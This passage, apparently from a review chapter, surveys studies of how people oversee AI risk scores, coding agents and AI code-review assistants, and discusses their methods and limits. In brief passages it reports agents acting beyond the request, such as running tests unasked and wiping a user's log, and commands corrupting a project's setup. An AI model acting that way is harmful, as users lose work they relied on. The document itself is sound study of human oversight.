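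Researchers could estimate the visitor's effect by comparing a programmer's behavior during a visit with her usage log from ordinary days, if she agrees. If she spends four seconds on routine prompts with a visitor present and one second on similar prompts without one, some of the care the visitor saw was probably a response to the visit. Without such a comparison, carelessness in front of a visitor is better evidence of how she usually works than care is. The same is true in think-aloud sessions and hospital observations.

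### Child-welfare workers and a risk score

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, used contextual inquiry to study child-abuse hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who had worked with an AI system for years. The system was a risk-scoring tool, not an agent. Since 2016, it had turned administrative records into a score from 1 to 20, which predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. A call screener ran the tool and recommended whether the county should investigate a report, and a supervisor made the decision. If the score was 18 or above, a supervisor who didn't want an investigation had to go through an override process.

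The researchers spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing over two visits within two weeks. They observed nine screeners and two supervisors, and interviewed those eleven people and two more supervisors. Workers thought aloud while they made decisions, but the researchers asked no questions during phone calls. The screeners took 32 calls, and only 7 led to a recommendation that used the score. The supervisors made 14 decisions with the score in an hour and a half. The team held interpretation sessions after each visit and eventually grouped 1,529 codes into four themes.

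One theme was that workers had information the tool lacked. Some discounted high scores that they thought came from parents in a dispute repeatedly reporting each other. Another theme was that workers knew little about the tool, because the county had deliberately told them little in case they manipulated it. They experimented to learn more, guessing scores before running the tool or running it with and without a particular relative. They learned a good deal this way, but some of their conclusions were wrong. Many believed that adding people to a report raised the score, when a larger number of children lowered it.

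Workers also described pressure to agree with the scores. An internal team held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode the highest scores, and some workers said they sometimes followed a score against their own judgement. They also had to explain each override in writing, which they found tedious.

Watching people work can correct a wrong answer that an interview alone would leave in place. One screener said that the score had never changed their recommendation, but the researchers watched this person switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score. The score was below the level that makes an investigation mandatory, yet the screener explained, "I have to recommend it".

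A log of scores and decisions would have been misleading in a different way. It would have shown a high score followed by a recommendation to investigate, as if the phone call had worried the screener from the start. A reader couldn't have distinguished workers who agreed with a score from those who were afraid to override it, or learned that the county's count of overrides contributed to that fear. Officially, one screener and one supervisor handled each case, but people in the open office discussed puzzling scores together. One worker held back when entering types of allegation to avoid raising a score unfairly, so the score in the log partly reflected that worker's judgment.

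De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed logs of past decisions made with the same tool and found that, overall, workers were able to override erroneous scores, which the visits could not have shown. They could only guess that workers were comparing the scores with other information. Kawakami and colleagues saw workers doing this, but could not tell from 21 scored decisions how often it led to the right result. Much of their evidence about pressure also came from interviews. The screener who changed a recommendation knew that the researchers had come to study the tool, and may have followed it partly for that reason.

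Later work makes that episode look unusual. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle, as workers had also told Kawakami and colleagues. They were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. This is compatible with the earlier study, which showed that a score can change a recommendation but not that it often does. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022), which summarises a companion study of the Allegheny tool, reports that workers reduced the tool's racial disparities, whether or not they meant to.

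### The arithmetic of small samples

The usual advice for contextual inquiry is to visit 10 to 20 people. Suppose a fraction *p* of all programmers have some habit, and a researcher picks *n* of them at random. The chance that none of them has the habit is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one who does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 10% of programmers approve prompts from their phones, a study of 19 people will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9^19, or 0.86. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo use the same formula to explain a famous rule in usability testing, that five users are enough. Jakob Nielsen, a usability expert, found that one user reveals 31% of a product's usability problems on average, so five should reveal about 84% of them. But the slides point out that this assumes a typical problem affects 31% of users. Five people are far too few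 for rarer problems:

| Share of people with the habit | 5 people | 11 people | 19 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 0.84 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The formula also works for events. If each of the 19 programmers answers 40 prompts, the researcher sees 760. An event that occurs once in 500 prompts, such as an agent asking to delete the wrong folder, has a probability of 1 − 0.998^760, or 0.78, of turning up at least once. So even in a fairly large field study, the researcher has about a one in five chance of missing it. To raise the probability to 0.95, the researcher would need to watch about 1,500 prompts.

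These figures are optimistic because they assume that every prompt carries the same risk. Suppose the event happens only to the 10% of programmers who give their agents vague instructions, once in every 50 of their prompts on average. The overall rate is still one in 500, but the chance of seeing the event among the same 760 prompts falls to 0.66, because the study may include few of these programmers or none. The researcher also has to recognise what she sees. If a habit shared by 10% of people is recognisable in only half of the visits to those people, the chance of finding it among 19 participants drops from 0.86 to 0.62.

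Finding that a behavior exists is different from estimating how common it is. Beyer and Holtzblatt tell interviewers to assume that nothing a person does is unique to them. This is sensible for designers, who might otherwise dismiss an odd habit that many customers share, but it isn't evidence that the habit is common. They also recommend choosing people whose work differs as much as possible. That makes unusual practices easier to find, but the sample then doesn't represent programmers in general.

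Even a random sample of this size gives only a rough estimate of frequency. Suppose the screener's change of mind was the only one among the seven recommendations that Kawakami and colleagues watched. If those seven had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for how often scores change recommendations would be from less than 1% to 58%. Nineteen people are probably enough to discover a habit that 10% of programmers have, but measuring its frequency to within three percentage points would take a random sample of about 385.

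## People observed while supervising AI agents

Several research groups have watched people work with AI agents, mostly programmers in sessions of about an hour. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) give the broadest description of what supervising an agent involves in *The Work Behind Delegation*. They watched 19 developers work, then had them draw how they supervise an agent.

The participants had between 3 and 26 years of experience and used coding agents regularly. Each brought a task from a current project, such as fixing how a trading system handled orders. They met the researchers over Zoom for about 90 minutes. After a ten-minute interview, they shared their screens and thought aloud for up to about 40 minutes while working with their usual agents, and the researchers prompted anyone who stayed silent for long. In the last half hour, they divided their supervision into stages, drew them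 in order and marked any loops. Just before this, the researchers showed them an older model of the same kind of work.

### From five stages to seven

The older model is the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a person is in charge of an automated system such as an autopilot or an industrial robot. It has five stages. For example, a pilot plans the flight, then teaches the autopilot by entering instructions it can carry out. She monitors what it does and, if necessary, intervenes by changing the instructions or taking the controls. Afterwards she learns from what happened. Changing the instructions returns her to the teaching stage, and she uses what she learned in her next plan.

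Unlike an autopilot, which follows the course the pilot enters, a coding agent decides how to reach a goal, so Park and colleagues wanted to know whether the model still fitted. They built a new version from the first eight participants' diagrams, recordings and remarks, then compared it with each of the other 11 sessions in turn, removing one stage and adding one loop in the process. They stopped recruiting when later sessions produced no new stages.

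They then applied the seven stages to discussions on Reddit. They collected 41,757 posts from three developer forums, covering 17 May to 17 August 2026, and used a language model to find passages about supervising agents. They kept 102 of the threads with the most such passages. In a random 30 of those threads, the researchers tagged 1,114 passages by stage:

| Stage | What the developer does | Nearest part of Sheridan's model | Reddit passages |
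|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and the test of success | Plan and the first Teach | 204 |
| Monitor | Watches the agent while it works | Monitor | 73 |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | No separate stage | 74 |
| Review | Checks the finished work | Part of Monitor | 366 |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Teach, after an intervention | 127 |
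| Manual Fix | Corrects the work by hand | Part of Intervene | 40 |
| Update Assets | Records lessons in files that guide later work | Learn | 230 |

The first Teach stage disappears because an agent can work directly from a plan in ordinary language. One participant said that "the planning itself was the teaching". Learning also changes because developers can write lessons down where the agent will read them. If an agent keeps failing to account for the separate login route of a company's phone app, the developer can describe that route in the project's instruction file.

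A third of the Reddit passages concern Review and fewer than 7% concern Monitor. This fits the idea that people now do most of their checking after the agent has finished, but the counts measure what people write about, and uneventful monitoring gives them little to write about. The selection favoured people with a lot to say about their methods, and 70 of the 102 threads came from a forum for Claude Code users. The researchers could also see the language model's tags while doing their own tagging, so the two sets of tags were not independent.

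None of the seven stages is answering approval prompts, although much of the debate about oversight concerns them. Participants may have auto-approved most actions, or thought of approving as a small part of monitoring. Or they may have left it out because Sheridan's model, which they had just seen, has no such stage. The researchers told participants that they didn't have to follow the model, but acknowledge that seeing it first may have influenced how they divided up their work. Someone who had never seen it might instead have drawn, for example, a list of what the agent may and may not do alone.

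### Giving the agent its task

A person's first chance to control an agent is the request, and thinking aloud has shown that people sometimes leave out requirements they have in mind, which a record of prompts could not reveal. Eibl, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2025), in *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation*, studied eight graduate students and eight professional developers. Each used one of two AI tools to create or edit three programs, such as a calculator or a stopwatch, with one prompt per program. In 20 of the 48 tasks, the written prompt left out a requirement that the participant had just said aloud. Thirteen of the 16 people did this at least once. Some noticed only when they evaluated the result. One participant, for example, realised then that they should have told the program to keep checking for input.

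The tools are now outdated. One ran on GPT-3.5, and the researchers switched off its ability to ask clarifying questions. A current agent might ask about a missing requirement or guess it correctly. But the participants were the ones who left requirements out, and there is no obvious reason why people would have stopped doing so. The study may have caused some of these omissions, since people who have just said a requirement aloud may feel they have already communicated it.

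People also have to decide how much to ask for at once. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft employees work on 33 open issues (bug reports and feature requests) in open-source projects they had contributed to. In sessions of about an hour, participants used the agent in Cursor, a code editor. The agent ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model already old by 2026. Participants remotely controlled a researcher's computer, and the researcher told them to think aloud and to try the AI for everything.

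Some participants asked the agent to solve the whole issue. Others split the issue into smaller tasks and moved on from each one only when they were satisfied with the result. The second group averaged 11.0 prompts per issue, compared with 7.0 for the first, and were more likely to read the existing code themselves. They succeeded on 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for the first group.

This is weaker evidence for close supervision than it appears, because participants chose their own strategies and may have handed over whole issues of a different kind from those they split up. "Success" also meant only that the participant was satisfied enough with the change to submit it, in some cases after further setup or tests. Nobody checked independently whether the fixes were correct, so missing a bug could count as success, while finding it too late to fix could count as failure. Participants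 succeeded on 10 of the 19 issues where they tested and debugged by hand, and on 6 of the 10 where they did not. The way success was measured may help explain why testing and debugging by hand was not associated with more success. Another likely reason is that people debug mostly when something has already gone wrong.

### Watching and waiting

Park and colleagues' participants insisted that monitoring a running agent and waiting for it were different activities. When they monitored, they read the agent's reasoning, watched its commands and file changes, and looked for obvious mistakes. While waiting, one participant planned the next task, and another did other work or "just" watched YouTube. A third alternated between monitoring and waiting, reading for a while, going away, and stopping the agent if something seemed badly wrong when they came back.

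Someone monitoring an agent can stop it before it deletes the wrong folder. If they are waiting for it to finish instead, they will find out afterwards, when review may be too late to help. A programmer can safely go to lunch while the agent runs if she has confined it to a disposable copy of the project, but the limits she set beforehand are her only protection while she is away.

Kumar and colleagues report that participants followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts. This seems to contradict the picture above, but it is weak evidence of how often people watch a familiar agent when they are alone. The label for this activity also covers "waiting for" the agent's steps, so it would include someone who looked at the screen without paying attention. Most participants had also never used Cursor before, and they were working on a researcher's computer during a video call, where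 they had little opportunity to do something else.

*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) uses a more careful scheme for labelling what developers do. The researchers recorded ten experienced developers using GitHub's agent, Copilot, to add features to an unfamiliar web application, in sessions of up to two and a quarter hours. The labels separate monitoring the agent, reviewing its changes and being idle. They also separate asking the agent to check its work from checking it oneself, which other studies could easily treat as the same activity. The researchers sorted the developers into four groups by how well their code worked and how well they could explain it. The groups that most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time testing it themselves.

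With only ten participants in four groups, this pattern justifies only further study. Still, a request to "make sure the tests pass" could look like careful oversight in a record of prompts when the person has handed the checking to the agent. Visible activity also doesn't prove that a person understood the code. One participant passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, while another passed few and explained theirs well.

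People who notice a problem don't always act on it. One of Kumar and colleagues' participants saw that the agent was going down the wrong path but let it continue, saying, "I am scared it will break something". Another realised from a long delay that the tests were failing, but worked on the problem by hand without telling the agent, until it found the failure itself. Both participants had a stop button and information that the agent lacked. But stopping might have left the first participant's code half changed, which could have been worse than letting the agent finish. In a usage log, both episodes would probably appear as uninterrupted runs, with no sign that the person had objected.

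Participants stopped the agent early after 11% of their prompts. They stopped 39% of responses with more than three actions, such as edits and commands, and 9% of the rest. Kumar and colleagues also report that participants stopped 61% of responses with terminal commands and 21% of those without. Both rates are well above the overall 11%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or count something different. Participants had some reason to worry about commands. One agent ran tests without being asked and wiped out the test log a participant was reading, and another participant gave up on an issue after a series of commands corrupted the project's setup.

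One remedy is to make the agent pause. *Pista*, the spreadsheet agent in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), splits its work into steps that the user can inspect and change. Sixteen people tried both Pista and an ordinary agent. According to the paper, taking part in each step let them find errors they would have missed by checking only at the end. But the tool's novelty may have helped, and the sessions could not show whether people would still inspect each step after a month of daily use.

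### Scanning in place of reading

In February 2025 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for a way of programming in which he accepted whatever the AI wrote. "I don't read the diffs anymore," he said. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) analysed think-aloud videos that programmers who use the term had posted on YouTube and Twitch. These programmers did look at the code, but they rarely read it line by line. Sarkar and Drosos call this "impressionistic scanning".

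A programmer scanning a diff jumps from point to point. The editor shows added lines in green and deleted lines in red, so she can quickly see the size and rough shape of the change. She looks for a familiar function name or reads a comment the AI has written, and slows down to read the surrounding lines if something seems out of place. One programmer accepted many diffs within two seconds each, apparently because they could see immediately that the code was what they wanted. Some also scanned to prepare for later, since knowing how the code was organised made the next change easier to judge.

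Scanning a diff can lead a programmer to reject a change that is the wrong size or uses the wrong function, so it is more than rubber-stamping. But it catches only mistakes that are visible at a glance. If an agent writes a lockout that takes effect after six wrong passwords instead of five, the diff has the same size, colours and function names as the correct version. Only experiments with planted errors can show how often people miss such mistakes.

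Accepting something that looks roughly right can also cause trouble later. In one video, a programmer asked for historical exchange rates, meaning rates over a range of dates, but accepted a page that looked up only a single date. When they later asked explicitly for a range in another part of the program, the AI again wrote code for a single date, and the programmer blamed the earlier decision.

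Sarkar and Drosos began with 35 videos but analysed only five in full, which ran to about eight and a half hours and covered four projects. They chose videos with plenty of commentary and tried to exclude those in which people worked through long silences. This gave them more to analyse but left out the silent approvals that are hardest to interpret. The programmers were also performing for an audience. One refused to fix an error by hand because doing so would have departed from Karpathy's description.

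*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) argues that professionals read agent output more carefully. The researchers watched 13 developers, each with at least three years of professional experience, work for 45 minutes on their own tasks. Participants thought aloud, and the researchers asked questions throughout. The paper concludes that experienced developers plan before they implement and "validate all agentic outputs".

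One participant used the agent for explanations and wrote the code himself. Nine of the other 12, all working in areas they knew well, carefully reviewed every change. The remaining three were working in unfamiliar areas and did not necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions, tried out the program and corrected what went wrong, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra packages. So all 12 validated the output only if trying out the program counts as validation.

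One of the three, who was building a login system, kept close control of the agent by working from a 70-step plan, reviewing it, and never letting the agent carry out more than six steps at once. But a login page can work perfectly on the screen while storing passwords where anyone can read them, and neither the plan nor the screen would necessarily show this. Reading the code might not have helped someone who didn't know what a safe login system looks like, so the three may have been right to put their effort into checks they could do well.

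This split between familiar and unfamiliar work may be the paper's most important result, although it comes from 13 people recruited mostly through the researchers' own networks. It suggests that people read least where they are least able to predict the agent's mistakes. In Kumar and colleagues' sessions, participants knew the projects and looked at the diff after 67% of the responses that changed code, and at the agent's explanation after 31%. Sometimes their only check was to follow the agent as it worked, and after 23% of all prompts they did nothing further to verify the result.

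In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026), the price of running the models also influenced which model developers chose and what code they accepted, because every further correction costs money. The study used contextual inquiry and interviews with 14 developers in Bangladesh, who built a realistic application with their own tools. Some accepted code that they could not fully verify or explain. An observer who didn't know about the cost could easily mistake this for trust or carelessness. How well the developers understood the code depended on whether they had written it or whether it followed their team's shared conventions, not on their seniority.

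Reviewers may also be unable to tell whether the work is right. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether an agent's answers were correct, and could reply "Insufficient information to confirm". The researchers had intended each answer to be either correct or incorrect, but realised during the study that "insufficient" was a reasonable verdict on several of the answers. Reviewers who can only answer "yes" or "no" have no way to record that doubt.

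### Checking agents in a biology laboratory

Programmers can usually run code to see whether it works, but scientists often have no such test because a wrong analysis can produce a plausible number. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code perform ordinary research tasks. They describe three practices: auditing (examining the work after the agent has finished), monitoring (watching it during the run) and steering (setting the task and its limits beforehand). These correspond fairly closely to Review, Monitor and Plan.

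The best case concerns auditing. The laboratory had filmed fruit flies while a small light turned on and off, and asked an agent to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged across the group. Its results fell within the range the team had set as correct, so it would have passed on its output alone. When the team checked its method, they found it had used one fly to represent all the others, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

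*From Review to Reuse* (2026), a study of how people assess an agent's completed work, separates output checks from workflow checks. Output checks cover the final product, such as the rows in a spreadsheet, and workflow checks cover the steps that produced it. Participants often combined the two. In the case of the flies, only a workflow check could have found the mistake. But workflow checks take time, so it is unsurprising that people in interviews admit they rarely read traces. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

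A well-chosen plot can make checking easier. In another task, an agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment as the fly walked. Ryo first looked at a plot of the front left and front right legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot can look plausible even when the labels are wrong. Because Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, an agent that moves data between these programming languages can shift every label by one video frame, and the code will still run.

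Passi and Singh present this plot as an example of real-time monitoring, but it is weak evidence that anyone monitors agents this way. The team ran the tasks and examined the outputs and traces afterwards, rather than continuously watching the agents work. The plot shows what a helpful signal during a run might look like, but it is unknown whether a busy scientist would watch it.

The team also argued about how much to steer the agent. A short prompt gave it the goal and the data and left it to work out the method, while a long one supplied intermediate steps and ready-made pieces of code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that the long version could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would get credit for the scientists' thinking. In ordinary work, giving the agent the solution could be useful, but it takes effort, and a scientist who writes down every step to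 avoid checking the method later may have done much of the job herself. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long prompt cost more to run, the opposite of what Ryo had expected.

The people in this laboratory had the job of finding failures. A biologist with a deadline might never have opened the trace, and would then have published the right number without knowing that the agent had reached it for the wrong reason. Passi and Singh also describe individual episodes without saying how many runs the team examined, so their fieldwork shows that an agent can pass in this way but not how often.

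### How far a short session resembles an ordinary day

Some of these findings depended on an observer being present. Eibl and colleagues could identify the missing requirements only because they had both the spoken and written versions. A log could have recorded that the programmer accepted many diffs in two seconds, but not what they were looking for. The participant who was afraid to stop the agent might have described the episode in an interview, but only if they remembered it and were willing to talk about it. Observational records, such as Huang and colleagues' record of the 13 developers, also let readers check a study's summary against what each participant did.

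The amount of observation is small, though. Park and colleagues' 19 coding sessions add up to about 13 hours at most, and Huang and colleagues watched for just under ten hours. In both studies each person took part only once, so the researchers could not see whether someone's habits changed from day to day or as they came to trust an agent more.

Short sessions also change what researchers can observe. Park and colleagues asked for tasks with a clear goal that people could pursue in about 40 minutes and could share with strangers. This excludes overnight jobs and much confidential work. One developer on Reddit described agents that run "for days without interruption". Someone supervising such a job would spend nearly all of it waiting, but in a 40-minute session each wait can last only a few minutes. The short session also leaves little time for approval fatigue to develop.

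The volunteers were probably not typical. Park and colleagues required regular use of agents for substantial work, so their participants probably had settled routines, and most were paid about $100 or more. In Kumar and colleagues' study, 19 people took part and 26 others declined or didn't reply to the invitation. People who feel uneasy about how little they check have a reason to decline.

Being watched probably made people more careful here too, so the three professionals who did not necessarily read unfamiliar code are better evidence of ordinary habits than the nine who reviewed every change. Kumar and colleagues' participants, however, may have supervised their tool less skilfully than one they had chosen, because it was new to them and they had been told to use it for everything. Park and colleagues recommend observing developers for longer and less intrusively, which could show whether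 someone who reads the first ten diffs still reads the fiftieth.

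## Programmers reviewing code with an AI assistant

A programmer who gives an agent a task at least knows what she asked for, but a colleague reviewing her pull request may have only a few minutes and know only what he reads in its description. An AI assistant may comment on the change, whoever wrote it, so that he has to judge the comments as well as the code. An AI may also have written the code, whether or not he has an assistant to help him review it.

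### When reviewers want an assistant's comments

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) studied AI comments at the Swedish company WirelessCar. It began with interviews with seven employees about ordinary reviews. Large pull requests sat unread because people didn't dare to pick them up, and reviewers often lacked an explanation of why a colleague had made a change. One engineer said that even a three-minute interruption set him back 20 minutes. Nobody reported using AI as a formal part of review.

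The researchers then built an assistant that could search the diff, the rest of the code and the ticket describing the feature. Ten developers each reviewed two of the company's pull requests while thinking aloud, with researchers watching. For one pull request, the assistant gave a summary and pointed out possible problems before the developer started, while for the other it answered only when asked.

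Most developers preferred to see the assistant's comments first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. One also wanted them for small, low-risk changes, where he would "let AI do most of the work". Some preferred to ask for help instead when they knew the code well or wanted to stay in control of the review. These preferences are reasonable ways to save effort, but in unfamiliar code reviewers are least able to recognise a wrong comment or notice what the assistant missed. Another developer expected the assistant to most benefit colleagues who usually skim a change and reply that it looks good, but that depends on whether they would check the assistant's comments or just skim them.

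Developers distrusted comments that were wrong, such as one about a missing import that wasn't missing. They also complained about long answers, and some struggled to tell important findings from minor ones. In the earlier interviews, an engineer had described alert fatigue from unreliable automatic checks, saying that "you stop reading them" and then miss the real problems. The study reports why developers dismissed comments but not how many they dismissed. Each developer also used the assistant for only two reviews, which is too few for alert fatigue to develop.

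False alarms may matter less when the assistant has a narrower job, because a reviewer can probably judge a comment about a coding convention faster than a warning about a subtle bug. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025) cites a favourable report on AutoCommenter, which checks code against best practices.

### How comments steer attention

One WirelessCar developer worried about getting "a bit colored" by the assistant's suggestions and missing something else. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had already tested this with 29 participants, all but one working as professional developers. They reviewed short programs, such as a tic-tac-toe game, that contained planted errors. They did a third of the 72 reviews without help, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4), and a third starting from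 a review that correctly identified every planted error. The researchers had written this last review themselves but told participants it was generated automatically.

| | No help | ChatGPT's review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied, on average | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, across 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
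| Planted errors in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |

Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's comments added about 4.7 issues of their own, compared with 7.7 for unaided reviewers. Part of the difference arose because ChatGPT had already reported some of the obvious problems. But reviewers also concentrated on the places it had pointed to. Each commented on about as much code as an unaided reviewer, but there was more overlap in the lines they commented on. In one example, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them had mentioned, while three who started from ChatGPT's review raised only three such issues. A team that assigns two reviewers so that one can catch what the other misses would lose some of that benefit if both started from ChatGPT's review.

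Suppose an assistant reviews the login lockout and comments that a variable has a vague name and that a value might be empty. Both comments are correct, so the reviewer reads the lines around them and suggests fixes. In another file, the program never resets its count of wrong passwords after a successful login, so a customer who mistypes once a day from Monday will be locked out on Friday. The reviewer may miss this fault because dealing with the comments used up his time, or because he assumed that a file without comments was fine. More time would help only in the first case. Tufano and colleagues recorded which lines people commented on, but that isn't enough to tell the two causes apart.

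The evidence that steering made reviewers miss planted errors is also weaker than the paper suggests. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of these errors on average, yet the final reviews by people who used them contained no more than unaided reviews, which contained 50%. If people and ChatGPT found errors independently, the combined reviews should contain 1 − (0.50 × 0.58), or 71%. But they probably notice many of the same easy errors. If unaided reviewers would have found everything ChatGPT found, the combined reviews would contain 50% even without steering. A better test would compare how often aided and unaided reviewers found the errors ChatGPT missed. The estimate is also imprecise, as the results are compatible with ChatGPT's review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted error.

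The additional issues that ChatGPT raised were mostly less serious. Two outside developers rated them 1.6 on average on a three-point scale, compared with 2.2 for the planted errors, although the raters agreed only modestly (weighted kappa of 0.315). One serious error that ChatGPT missed made a number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

Neither kind of help saved a significant amount of time or made reviewers more confident. Tufano and colleagues explain that reviewers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They had to do this even with the perfect review, so the result still matters now that models are better than GPT-4. A better assistant doesn't make a careful reviewer faster if the reviewer can't know that its comments are right and complete. Reviewers might save time by no longer checking after months of good comments, but a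 single session couldn't show this.

The WirelessCar researchers made one version of their assistant wait for questions, partly to avoid steering reviewers. They didn't measure which faults people missed, so it is unknown whether this worked. Most developers preferred the version that commented first. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the tool's comments only after reviewers have submitted their own. A WirelessCar developer similarly proposed asking for a summary, looking for problems himself, and then asking the assistant whether there were any more.

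### Reviewing code labelled as AI-written

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether believing that an AI wrote code changes how carefully people review it. In the study, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code, but some passages carried false labels that attributed them to a fictional chatbot and showed the prompt it had supposedly received. Each passage carried the label for some participants but not for others, to isolate the effect of the belief.

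The eye tracker measured fixations, when the eye rests on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds, and saccades, the jumps between fixations. Short jumps suggest close reading, and long ones suggest skimming. Participants looked at a 25-line passage for about 15 seconds longer when it had the label, a 60% increase. They looked at a complicated six-line passage for about five seconds longer, a 33% increase, but the difference was negligible for simpler code. The length of the jumps hardly changed.

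Many participants said in interviews that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their jumps were no shorter. Others said they had treated all the code alike, but they tended to give the labelled passages a quick extra look. One test manager trusted AI-written code more than human code and said they paid it little attention, but they spent longer on labelled files than on unlabelled ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how practitioners decide what agents may do, cites these results as evidence of a gap between reviewers' intentions and their behaviour.

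The gap is clear in cases like the test manager's, but participants who said they had been more thorough may have been right. Someone who reads a function twice makes jumps of the same length both times, and may find a bug only on the second reading. Khojah and colleagues cite research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. The files in their study contained planted errors, but they chose not to score who found them, so it is unknown whether the extra seconds helped.

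Some of those seconds may also have had little to do with suspicion of AI. Fourteen participants used the prompt in the label, either to find out what the code was for or to check whether it did what the prompt asked. Switching between prompt and code takes time, so a label without a prompt might have had a smaller effect. The prompt is worth supplying in real reviews because reviewers can use it to spot a missing feature that the diff alone would not show. One participant also used it to ask the author whether a discrepancy was intentional.

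Participants also had no tests to read. In an earlier eye-tracking study that Khojah and colleagues cite, reviewers who believed a machine had written a change looked less at the code and more at the tests. Labelling a change as AI-written might therefore lead reviewers to look less at the code at work, where tests are usually available. Many employers had told their staff to be careful with AI-written code without explaining how, and participants disagreed about whether the author or the reviewer was responsible for verifying it.

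### Pull requests without comments

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, looked for signs of review in the records of open-source projects. They compared pull requests that people wrote alone, pull requests that people wrote with an AI agent, and pull requests from automated accounts, all in the same projects and over the same period. Other people had left no comment or review on 79% of the merged AI-co-authored pull requests, compared with 20% of those that people wrote alone. The difference was largest for contributors who had no earlier code in the project:

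| Merged pull requests | Comments | Reviews | Average time to merge | No feedback from another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, among the top half of code owners | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.03 days | 61% |
| Person alone, among the top half of code owners | 2.58 | 4.98 | 2.32 days | 15% |
| Person with AI, no earlier code | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 days | 87% |
| Person alone, no earlier code | 2.99 | 5.52 | 3.68 days | 23% |
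| Automated account | 3.25 | 3.21 | 2.42 days | 2% |

The fast merges add little evidence that projects accept AI-assisted code without looking at it, because a pull request that doesn't wait for a reviewer will merge sooner.

Smaller or easier changes could explain the pattern in these projects, but there is no direct evidence that they do. Gao and colleagues suspect that people used AI mainly for easy tasks, though they didn't compare the size or type of the changes. They also cite earlier work in which pull requests involving AI tended to be larger and slower to review.

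There is even less support for the idea that AI-assisted code needed fewer comments because it was better. If that were the reason, pull requests from the automated accounts should also have received few comments, but they received about as many as human ones, and projects merged only 55% of them. The leading code owners had 73% of their AI-co-authored pull requests merged, compared with 90% of those they wrote alone. These figures are evidence against the code being better, but they don't prove it was worse, because people may use AI for riskier experiments that they are happy to abandon.

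A third possibility is that programmers checked the code before they opened the pull request. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), 11 of the 16 participants who delegated the coding to an AI spent the verification stage examining its code by hand. Gao and colleagues' data would not include this kind of checking. When an agent opens the pull request itself, people may have to ask for corrections there, which could explain why those pull requests have so many comments.

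The contributors with no earlier code may not be newcomers either. Projects merged their work within about four hours, usually without comment, which would be odd if they were strangers. Gao and colleagues measured code ownership just before each project's first AI-co-authored pull request, so anyone who became a regular developer after that still counted as having no earlier code. They also did not link different usernames belonging to one person. People who used AI opened at least 13 pull requests each on average, compared with about seven for those who worked alone, so many of the AI users were probably regular contributors, some perhaps with permission to merge their own work.

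These records are therefore good evidence that a second person seldom gave written feedback, which matters to any team that relies on a second opinion, but weak evidence that nobody read the code. A comment wouldn't prove careful reading either. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can stay active without evaluating the work. To find out whether AI-assisted changes get too little review, researchers could compare how often they and human-written changes of similar size and type later need a bug fix or have to be reversed.

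### The effort of checking

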